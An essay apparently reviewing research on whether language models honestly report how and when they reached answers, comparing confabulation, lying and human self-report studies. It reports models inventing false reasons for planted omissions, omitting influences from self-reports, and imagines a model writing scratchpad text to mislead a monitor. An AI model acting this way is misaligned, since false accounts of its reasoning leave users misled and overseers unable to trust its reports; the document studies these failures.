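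*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small self-published study, asked two Claude models about influences on their answers to 30 estimation questions. Each question came with a misleading figure, such as a claim that Senegal has 54 million people (the actual number is about 18 million). When asked to list anything in the prompt that *could* bias their estimate, the models named the figure almost every time, even on questions where it had no measurable effect. When asked to list only what *actually changed* their estimate, they named it in 8.9% of trials if they made the list before the estimate and in 5.0% if they made it afterwards.

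These lower rates were more informative. When an estimate had moved at least 15% toward the misleading figure, the models named the figure in 42% of trials, compared with 4.5% otherwise. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, although estimates moved that far in only 24 trials. In the other 58% of those 24 trials, the models left the figure off a list of things that had changed their estimate, which comes close to denying its effect. The models may not have used any internal record to make these reports, since an outsider who saw an estimate of 50 million could also guess where it came from.

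Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that models misdescribe how they reached an answer, in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted a sentence in the reasoning that told the model to leave out an obvious candidate. Some versions gave a mild reason, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Without the planted sentence, Einstein appeared in over 99% of lists. The planted sentences removed the expected name from between 56% and 93% of lists, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

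The researchers then asked why the name was missing. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own:

| Model | Disclosed a mild reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When the models did not disclose the real reason, they typically made one up, for example that they had wanted a variety of fields or that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because Hao and colleagues seem to have counted all 30,000 trials, including those in which the name appeared on the list anyway and there was nothing to disclose. In trials with a mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 kept the name 44% of the time, so its disclosure rate in the rest could be as high as 63%.

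At least some replies described the planted sentence, so the models could apparently read it. They could have explained the omission correctly just by looking at their own reasoning, without access to their activations. A model that gives a false reason here is unlikely to be more accurate about a decision that left no written trace. The large gap between mild and extreme reasons also suggests that what a model discloses depends on how the reason sounds.

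*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change, which researchers can check by running the model on the edited text. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. However, they may just be better at recognizing which words matter to the task. Their edits also came closer to the reasons people give, which would be expected if they were using general knowledge about the text. It would be useful to test whether a model's predictions change more often in response to its own edits than to another model's.

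### Nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers

If reasoning produces an answer, it should change when the answer changes. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this with factual questions and documents that contradicted the correct answer. One document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, as a politician. When the document appeared in conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted the claim. When prompted to rely on its own knowledge, it rejected the claim. Both times it recited the same facts, that Seki is an astronomer, discovered a famous comet in 1965 and teaches guitar.

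Across eight model setups, the study found 71 pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. It removed phrases such as "the document says" and then used a standard measure to compare the meaning of the two chains of thought in each pair. The average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when both answers were the same and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer, and that result is based on 12 pairs.

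The measure probably exaggerates the effect because it mostly picks up what a text is about. Two paragraphs on the same astronomer will score as similar even if one contains a decisive "not". The result also doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. It suggests that a model would often learn little about how it had decided by rereading its reasoning, because most of the text would have fitted either answer.

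The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, after their reasoning and before their final answer. On questions about obscure people and works, the ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the fact before it saw the document. The correlation was 0.134, so prior knowledge accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Models were also more likely to follow the document when they reported lower confidence. Jeripity Venkata concludes that overseers should pay attention to a model's stated confidence rather than its argument.

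I think this goes too far for such a weak signal. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the link between confidence and the decision reversed when the instructions changed. It is also unclear what stated confidence measures. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), it partly reflects whether the model is inclined to commit to an answer or to abstain. This state is present before the model is asked to choose, so confidence ratings may carry some information about a decision. But they would show how firm the decision is rather than when it was made, since a late decision can be as firm as an early one.

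### Explaining a mistake

Models can also give elaborate accounts of their own errors. For *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers to a question about happiness and asked them to work out which author was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct authors and asked the model to explain its choices.

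DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used a form of the word "stereotype", and the passages that Lee read applied it to the model's own reasoning. Yet when the models got only the three texts, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, and 18 of its 96 explanations mentioned stereotypes.

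This is a case study of only three texts, and it measures how well the models judged the authors, not how well they explained themselves. A model can judge badly and still explain correctly why it did. DeepSeek V4 usually attributed the teenager's formal answer to one of the adults, which fits the stereotype it said it had relied on. But once a model has the correct answers, it can work out this explanation from the text alone. Such an admission, however fluent, is therefore no evidence that the model examined how it reached its answer. The same would apply if a model readily admitted that it had decided in advance.

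### Asking whether the answer came first

No published study appears to have asked a model whether or when it had decided on its answer and then compared the reply with a measurement of when it committed to that answer. Researchers do have such measurements, such as Zhang and colleagues' commitment time and Boppana and colleagues' probes.

Some experiments come close to testing whether a model knows when it reached its answer. Okcu and colleagues asked their model about its beliefs while it navigated a grid and compared its replies before and after it settled on a move. The replies were about equally accurate (82.8% before and 83.0% after), but the excerpted questions were about the model's beliefs, not about when it made its decision.

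*Don't Ask* (2026) had models rate how they had felt while writing their previous response, then compared the ratings with a probe's measurements of their state at that time. The ratings were related to the earlier state, but asking the question also shifted the state that the probe measured. Asking a model whether it had already decided on its answer could have a similar effect.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) questioned an "oracle" model that reads another model's activations and describes them in words. The oracle could often identify the answer the other model would give before that model had written one. But its success depended on how the question was worded. On a control test with the same oracle and the same activations, rewording the question raised the number of correct replies from 2 of 16 to 11 of 16. So if a model fails to report an early decision, researchers also need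 to show that the same wording works when the right answer is known.

Suppose a researcher did run the missing experiment. The numbers that follow are invented. The researcher picks 100 questions on which the model settled before it began to reason and 100 on which it settled late. After each answer, the researcher asks whether the model had already decided before it wrote its reasoning. It says yes on 80 of the early questions and 30 of the late ones:

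$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.80) - \Phi^{-1}(0.30) \approx 0.842 + 0.524 \approx 1.37$$

This looks like a respectable score. But now a second model, which sees only the questions and the written reasoning, guesses whether the first model had decided early. It says yes on 78 of the early questions and 31 of the late ones:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.78) - \Phi^{-1}(0.31) \approx 0.772 + 0.496 \approx 1.27$$

The outsider does almost as well without access to the first model's activations. The difference of 0.10 comes from two more hits and one fewer false alarm, which could easily be due to chance.

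In the grid experiment, the model typically settled on an answer after 32% of the reasoning in the shortest quarter of its chains of thought and after 60% in the longest quarter. Before it settled, 68% of its sentences described the grid, compared with 29% afterwards. An outsider who knew these patterns could estimate from the text alone when the model settled.

The difficulty of the question is an even simpler clue. Suppose that 90 of the 100 early questions are easy, but only 20 of the 100 late ones are. The invented replies might then break down like this:

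| Questions | "Already decided" when it settled early | "Already decided" when it settled late | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78 of 90 | 17 of 20 | 0.07 |
| Hard | 2 of 10 | 13 of 80 | 0.14 |
| All | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.37 |

On easy questions, the model says about 86% of the time that it had already decided, whether or not it had, compared with about 17% of the time on hard ones. Its replies depend almost entirely on difficulty, and its overall score is high because most of the questions it decided early are easy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns about the same shortcut in tests of whether models know what they know.

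Comparing questions of equal difficulty helps, but some differences will always remain within each group. Hard questions with early decisions are also rare, and because there are only 10, one more yes would raise the d′ in that row from 0.14 to 0.46.

A better method is to keep the question fixed and vary only the point at which the model settles on an answer. The researcher chooses a question on which the model normally settles late. On half the trials, the researcher steers the model toward an answer at the colon, then stops steering. On every trial, the researcher prefills the same written reasoning before asking the model about its decision. Difficulty and text are then identical across trials, so an outsider who sees only the text must score a d′ of zero. If the model answers "already decided" on 60 of 100 steered trials and 45 of 100 others, its d′ is only 0.38. If that result held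 up over more trials, it would still be much better evidence of access to an internal state than the 1.37 above.

Ferrara used another method to keep models from reading their own text, removing the task and the output before asking the question. This method wouldn't work for asking about a past decision, because removing the text would also remove any stored trace of the decision.

The steering has to actually make the model commit early, which the researcher would need to confirm with a probe or by interrupting the model. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered decisions about whether to call a tool, they changed between 7% and 79% of them, depending on the model and the task. The reasoning often then justified the new decision, so the researcher has to keep the written reasoning the same on all trials.

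The model might also answer yes because it detected a disturbance of some kind. A researcher could test for this by steering equally hard in an unrelated direction. The researcher could also steer toward "yes" on half of the trials and toward "no" on the other half, then ask which answer the model had first leaned toward. Detecting a general disturbance would not help the model answer that question. Singh and colleagues call for designs like these, in which real self-monitoring and a simpler explanation predict different replies.

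## What separates a lie from a confabulation

Suppose someone ran the missing experiment and found a model that settles on "plausible" at the colon, writes its three lines about Mbappé, and then tells the user that it had not decided beforehand. The reply would be false, but whether it would be a lie depends on what the model took to be true when it replied.

### The definition of lying and its disputes

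*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the traditional definition of lying into four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

A lie can be a true statement. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but by coincidence the comrade is in the cemetery. On the traditional definition the prisoner has still lied, while someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has not. So a researcher who checks a model's report against a probe learns at most whether the report is true. To tell whether the model lied, the researcher would also need to know what it believed.

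Philosophers dispute each of these conditions. Some deny that a liar must intend to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a student who cheated but tells the dean he didn't. The student knows the dean won't believe him, but also knows the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson calls this a lie because the student guarantees the truth of what he says, whether or not he hopes to convince anyone. Critics reply that nobody can guarantee the truth of a statement that both speaker and listener believe is false. If Carson is right, a model could lie without intending any effect on its reader.

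Philosophers also disagree about whether a liar must believe the statement is false. Carson thinks it may be enough not to believe it, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification while having no view on whether it is true. This would cover a model that registers that it cannot tell how it reached its answer but still says it worked it out step by step.

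People can also deceive with true statements. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Under the traditional definition, her answer is misleading but not a lie, although some philosophers count a true statement as a lie if it implies something the speaker believes is false. Silence is not a lie under the traditional definition either, so a model that follows a hint does not lie merely by leaving the hint out of its reasoning.

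### Confabulation, bullshit and self-deception

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) says that people confabulate when they tell a story that they believe but that the relevant evidence does not support. Henry, a patient with memory loss from brain damage, says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how he can already have four children, he says they are adopted, which they are not. He is filling a gap in his memory with something plausible and isn't trying to fool anyone.

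Many definitions of confabulation require the story to be false. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, objects that a patient who has lost access to the facts of his life might still guess his own age correctly while confabulating. On Bernecker's account, a confabulated memory has the wrong causal history. A genuine memory depends on an earlier representation, without which the person would not seem to remember the thing now. This is close to Lindsey's grounding condition. In this broader sense, a model that correctly reports its early decision only because it learned to say so would still be confabulating.

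Bernecker also discusses a definition by the philosopher William Hirstein, on which a person confabulates if they make a claim, believe it, are confident of it, have poor grounds for it, do not know that the grounds are poor, and should know. Bernecker thinks the requirement that they should know is too strict, because people often have no way of finding out. The requirement that they do not know is too loose, because it also covers someone who believes that their story is groundless but lacks the evidence to *know* it. A model could be in a similar position if it had a faint and unreliable sign that it had settled on its answer before reasoning. It would not know that its account was wrong, but it would be hard to call the account innocent.

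Like Bortolotti's definition, Hirstein's applies only to something that has beliefs. Anyone who doubts that language models have beliefs should therefore hesitate to say that models confabulate in this sense, just as they would hesitate to say that models lie. The weaker sense that suits models, a false account given without awareness that it is false, does not require beliefs.

Bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, differs from both lying and confabulation because the bullshitter doesn't care whether a claim is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, and someone who confabulates is trying to get it right. Haiku's claim to have used a calculator has been called bullshit, but it is hard to tell indifference from ignorance in a model. Its false account of how it adds could mean that information about the process isn't available when it writes the explanation,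 or that training never led the model to use it.

Frankfurt did not think people are in a much better position. Batista (2020), in *On Bullshit*, quotes him denying that the truth about oneself is the easiest to know. Frankfurt concludes that "sincerity itself is bullshit" because our natures are less stable than those of other things.

Self-deception requires a motive. *Self-Deception* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes someone who acquires and keeps a false belief against the evidence because of a desire or emotion, and who may act in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. If this works like deceiving another person, the self-deceiver has to believe both a claim and its opposite, and be fooled by a trick they are knowingly carrying out. One solution is to spread the process over time. For example, an official forges diary entries to hide a crime, forgets doing so, and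 a year later sincerely concludes from the diary that she is innocent. Alfred Mele's solution is to drop the requirement that self-deception be intentional. A mother who badly wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties may misread the signs without intending to mislead herself.

Like the official, a model whose reasoning the software has deleted may give a false account of a process that it could have described better earlier. But nobody forged anything, and the model did not want to forget. The closest thing to a motive in the experiments so far is a tendency to deny having thoughts, which Macar and colleagues suspect Gemma learned in training, but that tendency is not obviously a desire for the denial to be true.

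### Which statement would be the lie

Every step in the model's three lines about Mbappé can be true. If anything is false, it is the claim that the model used these steps to reach its answer. The text implies this claim without stating it, by following a request to think step by step, giving the premises first and putting "so" before the conclusion.

Under the traditional definition, post-hoc reasoning made up of true steps can mislead, as Mary's answer does, but it cannot be a lie. The model states the implied claim only if it writes something like "I worked it out from the fact that he is a footballer" or "I had not decided beforehand".

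To lie in such a reply, the model has to represent the reply as false. A state that means "plausible" can't do this, however early it formed, because the reply is about the history of the answer, not about football. Similarly, people who confabulate about a choice usually know what they chose, as Bortolotti stresses, but they lack information about how they came to choose it.

The same false denial can therefore be several different things:

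| What the model represents when it says "I had not decided beforehand" | What the denial is |
|---|---|
| That the sentence is plausible, and nothing about when it settled on this | Confabulation |
| That it settled during the steps, because it misread its own earlier state | An honest mistake |
| That it cannot tell when it settled | A lie on Shiffrin's view, otherwise closer to bullshit |
| That it settled before the steps | A lie, if it means the user to believe the denial |

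To be lying, the model also has to be using this information when it replies. Someone's diary may record that they made a decision in March, but if they have forgotten this and don't check the diary, they aren't lying when they say they made it in April.

A model could correctly represent that its answer came before its stated reasoning and still truthfully say some things that sound like denials. If different steps would have changed its answer, as they often did in Cox and colleagues' test on anachronisms, the model could fairly say "I thought it through before answering", but "The steps are where my answer came from" would be false. A researcher who wants to catch a lie needs a question that distinguishes these two claims.

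### When nothing false is claimed

Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so she explains her choice correctly even though she is wrong about the stockings. Roberto picked the pair because of its position without realizing it, so his explanation is a confabulation. Position also swayed Swati, but she takes the question "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request for good reasons. Her reason is bad, since the pairs are identical, but she has made no claim about what went on in her mind.

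A chain of thought can be like Swati's answer. Mathematicians publish proofs that do not retrace how they found the result, and nobody accuses them of lying. Likewise, if a user asks a model to explain why a sentence is plausible, an argument for its plausibility is a proper reply, whether the model arrived at the answer or the argument first. This defense does not cover claims about what the model did, such as "I used a calculator" or "I have not made up my mind yet", because they do not justify the answer.

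The defense also depends on what readers expect. In one of Carson's examples, two hardened negotiators misstate the highest price they would pay, and each knows that the other does this. Carson doesn't count these statements as lies, because neither negotiator is vouching for them. If every reader took a chain of thought as working notes and not as a record of how the answer arose, its form wouldn't imply anything false. But a reader who sees the text under a heading such as "thinking" has little reason to take it as working notes.

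Models often reason in a scratchpad that the user doesn't see, so some of their reasoning may not be addressed to anyone. The traditional definition of lying requires an addressee, although Kant thought that people could lie to themselves. But developers and monitoring systems may read the scratchpad, so it is unclear whether the reasoning lacks an addressee.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mickey and Danny believe that the FBI is tapping their phone, and Mickey tells Danny, "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow", to fool the agents. On the traditional definition, he isn't lying to the FBI, because he is talking to Danny. A broader definition counts it as a lie because Mickey wants someone within earshot to believe something false. A model that wrote "I am still undecided" in its scratchpad to mislead a monitor would be in Mickey's position. If the model had no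 representation of a monitor or any other reader, the same words would be false but not meant to mislead anyone.

### People who misreport why they chose

The shoppers come from a real experiment, which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Fifty-two passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have played a part, often with a worried look at the interviewer.

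Another of their studies comes closer to post-hoc reasoning. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold and rigid in the other, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating, so their overall opinion of him shaped their opinion of the details. Yet the students who disliked him reported the reverse, saying that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less.

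Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions from general ideas about what usually causes what. Their best evidence comes from an experiment using a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read the passage with a description of the baby's messy crib and some without. The description made no detectable difference to how moved they were, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the effect. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same pattern. If outsiders give the same answer, those who had the experience probably did not base their answer on it. Blandfort and Pawar use the same logic when they compare models' descriptions of themselves with those of other models.

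These studies are weaker evidence against introspection than their reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Bortolotti points out that a pair's position might make it look brighter, in which case some shoppers, like Sylvia, reported their reasons correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have been testing the wrong thing, because the cause of a decision is different from the decision process, and introspecting on that process is different from reasoning about it afterwards. Whether an answer came before its reasons is arguably part of the process, so people could report the order well even if they are bad at naming causes. The study of the teacher counts against this, but only through what the students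 said about causes.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

The stocking study shows that position mattered across the whole group, but it can't prove any single shopper wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed participants the face they had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it.

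Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting what they said later, they noticed at most 26%. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for faces they had really chosen. Some participants named features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had chosen, including one who praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

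This effect, called choice blindness, inspired the kind of test that Wu ran on language models. It has the same difficulty as that test, because a person who says nothing may still have noticed the swap. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that follow-up interviews had confirmed the effect, and that participants were not just afraid to speak up. Two studies from 2025 cast doubt on this. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) made the experimenter seem less reliable in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, and participants reported more of the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that participants' pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, and concluded that people detect the swap but hesitate to say so.

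If they are right, some of the most famous confabulations in psychology were closer to polite pretense. A participant who sees that the photograph is wrong and still explains why she chose it is saying something she believes false. But a widened pupil doesn't prove that she saw it. The eye may respond to a mismatch that never reaches the person's awareness. Marchant and colleagues' result is harder to explain away, because a person needs to have some inkling of a swap before the experimenter's manner can affect whether they mention it. (An experimenter who seems careless might also make people look more closely, and then they would detect more swaps, not just report more.)

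Split-brain patients provide the clearest case of a speaker who could not have known the real reason for his choice. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw that only the left half of his brain could see and a snowy scene that only the right half could see. He then pointed to matching pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow. The left half also controls speech, and it had no information about the snow. When they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he answered without hesitation that the claw goes with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

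Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain that makes sense of whatever the person does. The correct explanation was elsewhere in the patient's brain, but the part that spoke had no access to it. A language model that stores a trace of an early decision but never reads it when explaining itself would be in much the same position. The patient's surgery is unusual, though, so his case cannot show how often people with intact brains give such answers.

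### People who misreport when they decided

The human errors most relevant to a model's claim that its answer came first are errors about timing. In an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman that Nisbett and Wilson describe, high school students gave their opinions on 30 issues, including busing children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, they discussed busing in small groups whose members agreed with one another, except for one student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of those who had favored busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and reminded them that their answers could be checked.

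Students who had not taken part in such a discussion remembered their earlier views accurately. The others recalled having held roughly the view they held now. On average, those who had favored busing even remembered having opposed it more than the original opponents remembered opposing it. Nobody reported that the discussion had changed their mind. The students who took part knew their current opinion but were wrong about when they had formed it, although they had good reason to be careful.

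Researchers suspect models of the opposite error. The students believed their view predated the arguments that had produced it, while a model that rationalizes presents its arguments as the source of a view it already had. Both errors can be sincere. A model that outputs "I had already decided" might be making the students' mistake by assuming that its present answer was also its earlier one.

In the early 1980s, Benjamin Libet tried to measure when people decide to move. Participants flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a dot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they said where the dot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. On average, they placed this moment about 200 milliseconds before the movement. A slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before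 the movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts to prepare an act before the person is aware of having decided on it.

Critics have challenged both measurements. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed that this kind of build-up can occur without an early decision. In their model, brain activity drifts randomly until it crosses a threshold, and then the person moves. When researchers align many trials by the moment of movement and average them, the random drifts that ended in movement look like a steady climb. On this view, the decision occurs when the activity crosses the threshold. The same caution applies to a probe that reads a model's answer at the colon.

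The reported times are no more reliable. Participants have to match an inner event with the position of a moving dot, which people do imprecisely. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) had people press a button and played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds later, as if it marked the press. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided. The beep came after the decision, so it can't have changed when they decided. They must have partly inferred that time from when they seemed to have acted.

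Libet's work is therefore poor evidence that people decide before they know it, but Banks and Isham's result is good evidence that what happens after a decision can change people's sincere reports of when they made it. The effects are tiny, though. A person who is wrong by 50 milliseconds about when they decided to move a finger may still know whether they made up their mind before or after writing an essay, and most people could probably tell much of the time. The human studies show that people can give false accounts of when they decided without being dishonest, but they don't rule out accurate ones.

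### Whether awareness matters

A reader might object that the distinction between a lie and a confabulation makes no practical difference. If the stated steps did not produce the answer, someone who relies on them is misled whether or not the model knew this.

Bortolotti illustrates the objection with a company director who hires Tim over Arya and explains that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. But Arya performed just as well and had just as much experience, and the director's choice reflects a bias. Whether or not the director is aware of this, Arya loses the job and anyone who reads the explanation gets the same false picture of both candidates.

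The objection is right about whether to trust this one explanation, but the company also has to decide what to do about the director. If she knows her real reason, she is to blame for betraying the trust of those who asked. If she doesn't, she may be at fault for not checking her judgment, which is a different and usually less serious failing. Blame is less useful with a language model, because it is unclear what it would mean to hold a model responsible. But a developer who knew that its model lied and sold it anyway could be held responsible.

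The distinction matters mainly because it helps predict other behavior. A director who knowingly hides her reasons will probably give better-sounding ones when an auditor is coming, and she may well lie about other things. A director who is unaware of her reasons will make the same kind of mistake whether or not anyone is watching. Similarly, a model's confabulations should follow whatever seems plausible in general, as Haiku's claim to have used the schoolbook method of addition did. Its lies should vary with what it stands to gain and who it thinks is reading, so good behavior during a test would be much less reassuring if the model lies.

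The remedies differ too. A liar already has the true answer, and an overseer can try to get it by rewarding honesty or, if the liar is a model, by reading it from the model's activations. Someone who is confabulating has no better answer to give, so punishing false explanations would only encourage more convincing ones, unless the speaker can gain access to the missing information or learn to say "I can't tell". In the director's case, removing names and photographs from the applications would help even if she never found out that she was biased.

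Bortolotti thinks the main harm of confabulation is that people come to believe the reasons they make up. Roberto, for example, leaves the shop convinced that his stockings are brighter than the other three pairs. A model may likewise build on a reason it invented earlier in its output. Sincere errors may also be harder to catch than lies, because methods that detect conflicts between what a speaker says and what it represents internally will miss them.

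Bortolotti adds that made-up explanations benefit people by helping them see themselves as competent and coherent, which keeps them motivated and engaged with the world. Admitting ignorance would help them less, and the true explanation is usually unavailable to them. A model has no obvious need for this kind of support, so there is less reason to let it make up an explanation when it doesn't know the true one.

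### What belief and intent could mean for a model

The argument so far assumes that "believe" and "intend" apply to language models in the same way as to people. This is contested, partly because people disagree about what counts as believing or intending.

On a functional view, a belief is a state that represents something as true, responds to evidence, and guides what a system says and does in many situations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that if we can predict a system well by treating it as having beliefs and goals, then it has them in the only sense that matters. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) bases definitions for AI systems on this kind of idea. Roughly, a system believes something if it acts as it would if it had observed that the thing was true.

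Applied to the Mbappé question, this gives a demanding but intelligible standard. One could tell a model outright that it had settled on its answer before it began to reason and see what difference this makes to what it does next. It might check the answer less, or warn the user that the steps came second. If the model did the same things without being told, on just those occasions when it had settled early, it would believe in the functional sense that the answer came first. A state that affected only its reply to one particular question would be a much weaker candidate. (Attempts to verify what models believe are a subject in their own right.)

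Intent can also be defined functionally. Roughly, a speaker intends an effect if the prospect of that effect is why it acts as it does. Suppose the user would believe that the steps produced the answer no matter what the model wrote. If the model would then stop denying that it had decided early, the denial was meant to produce that belief. If it would write the same denial anyway, perhaps because such denials are common in its training data, the user's belief was a side effect.

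Some definitions of lying don't require beliefs or intentions. One that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites covers any behavior whose *function* is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. Training might produce such behavior. If people prefer answers that come with a neat derivation, training on their preferences will favor models that write one, whether or not it had anything to do with the answer. But this training rewards winning the reader's approval. It also leads readers to false beliefs about how the model works, but producing those beliefs is probably not the behavior's function. The definition also covers a harmless fly that looks like a wasp, which suggests that it is too broad to distinguish lying from other ways of misleading.

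Sceptics think ordinary words such as "lie" attribute too much to a language model. One widely accepted definition of making a statement requires a speaker to believe that the words have a standard use and to intend the hearer to recognize that they are being used that way. On that definition, a system without beliefs or intentions couldn't make any statement, true or false. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests a less drastic description, in which a chatbot plays a character or holds many possible characters open at once. On this view, when the character deliberately says something false, the model is playing a liar, but it doesn't follow that anything behind the character believes otherwise.

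This view fits some of the results on self-report well. Shkolnikov's models reported a secret choice that they had never made, as someone in character would. But the view may not remove the practical problem. A model that plays a character who hides its reasons actually hides them from the user, whereas an actor who plays a poisoner does not poison anyone. To play the part consistently, the model would also need to represent what the character is hiding, and that representation could meet the functional standard for belief.

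A model's denial that its answer came first can fall between a lie and a confabulation. The entry *Self-Deception* reports that some philosophers think a person can be in between believing and not believing something. Someone who avoids opening a bill may act in some ways as if they knew what was in it and in other ways as if they didn't. A model could be in a similar state about its own decision. It might reveal or deny the order of events depending on how a user asks, much as models' answers about planted reasons vary with whether those reasons sound mild or extreme. There may then be no fact about whether it really believes that its answer came first. Researchers could still find out when the information guides its behavior, and whether it does so when the model denies the order of events.

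## Evidence on whether models that rationalize are aware of it

A model is aware that it is rationalizing, in the functional sense, if it represents that its answer came before its stated reasoning and treats this as a fact about itself. A probe alone cannot show such awareness, since Ferrara's probes detected changes that Qwen never reported.

The following findings would support awareness, from weakest to strongest:

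- A probe can read from the activations that the answer did not come from the reasoning.
- Changing this information changes what the model does.
- The model uses the information as a fact about itself, for example by trusting its own steps less or by warning the user.
- The model hides the information, and does so more when it gains something by hiding it.

The condition about gain is needed because false reports can arise in other ways. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, although nothing in the system favors misleading anyone. Shkolnikov therefore compares denying a real trade, which protects the profits, with admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. A system that is merely unreliable should make both errors,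 while one that is hiding something should mostly make the first. A researcher could likewise check whether a model denies early decisions it made more often than it claims early decisions it didn't make.

### Probes for motivated reasoning

Before a model writes anything, probes can predict whether it is about to argue for an answer suggested by a hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) call such arguments motivated reasoning. They tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint toward each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct.

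Mirtaheri and Belkin labeled the probes' training data by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint. A response was "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it chose that option both times, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. They used a keyword search to exclude responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. Distinguishing motivated from aligned responses is more useful, since both end in the hinted answer. On this task, Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes that read only the activations from before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes that read the activations at the end of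 the reasoning did better, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

The comparison somewhat favors the probes because they were trained on thousands of labeled examples, while the monitor had only instructions. Training a classifier on the same labels but giving it only the text would show how much of the probes' advantage comes from the activations.

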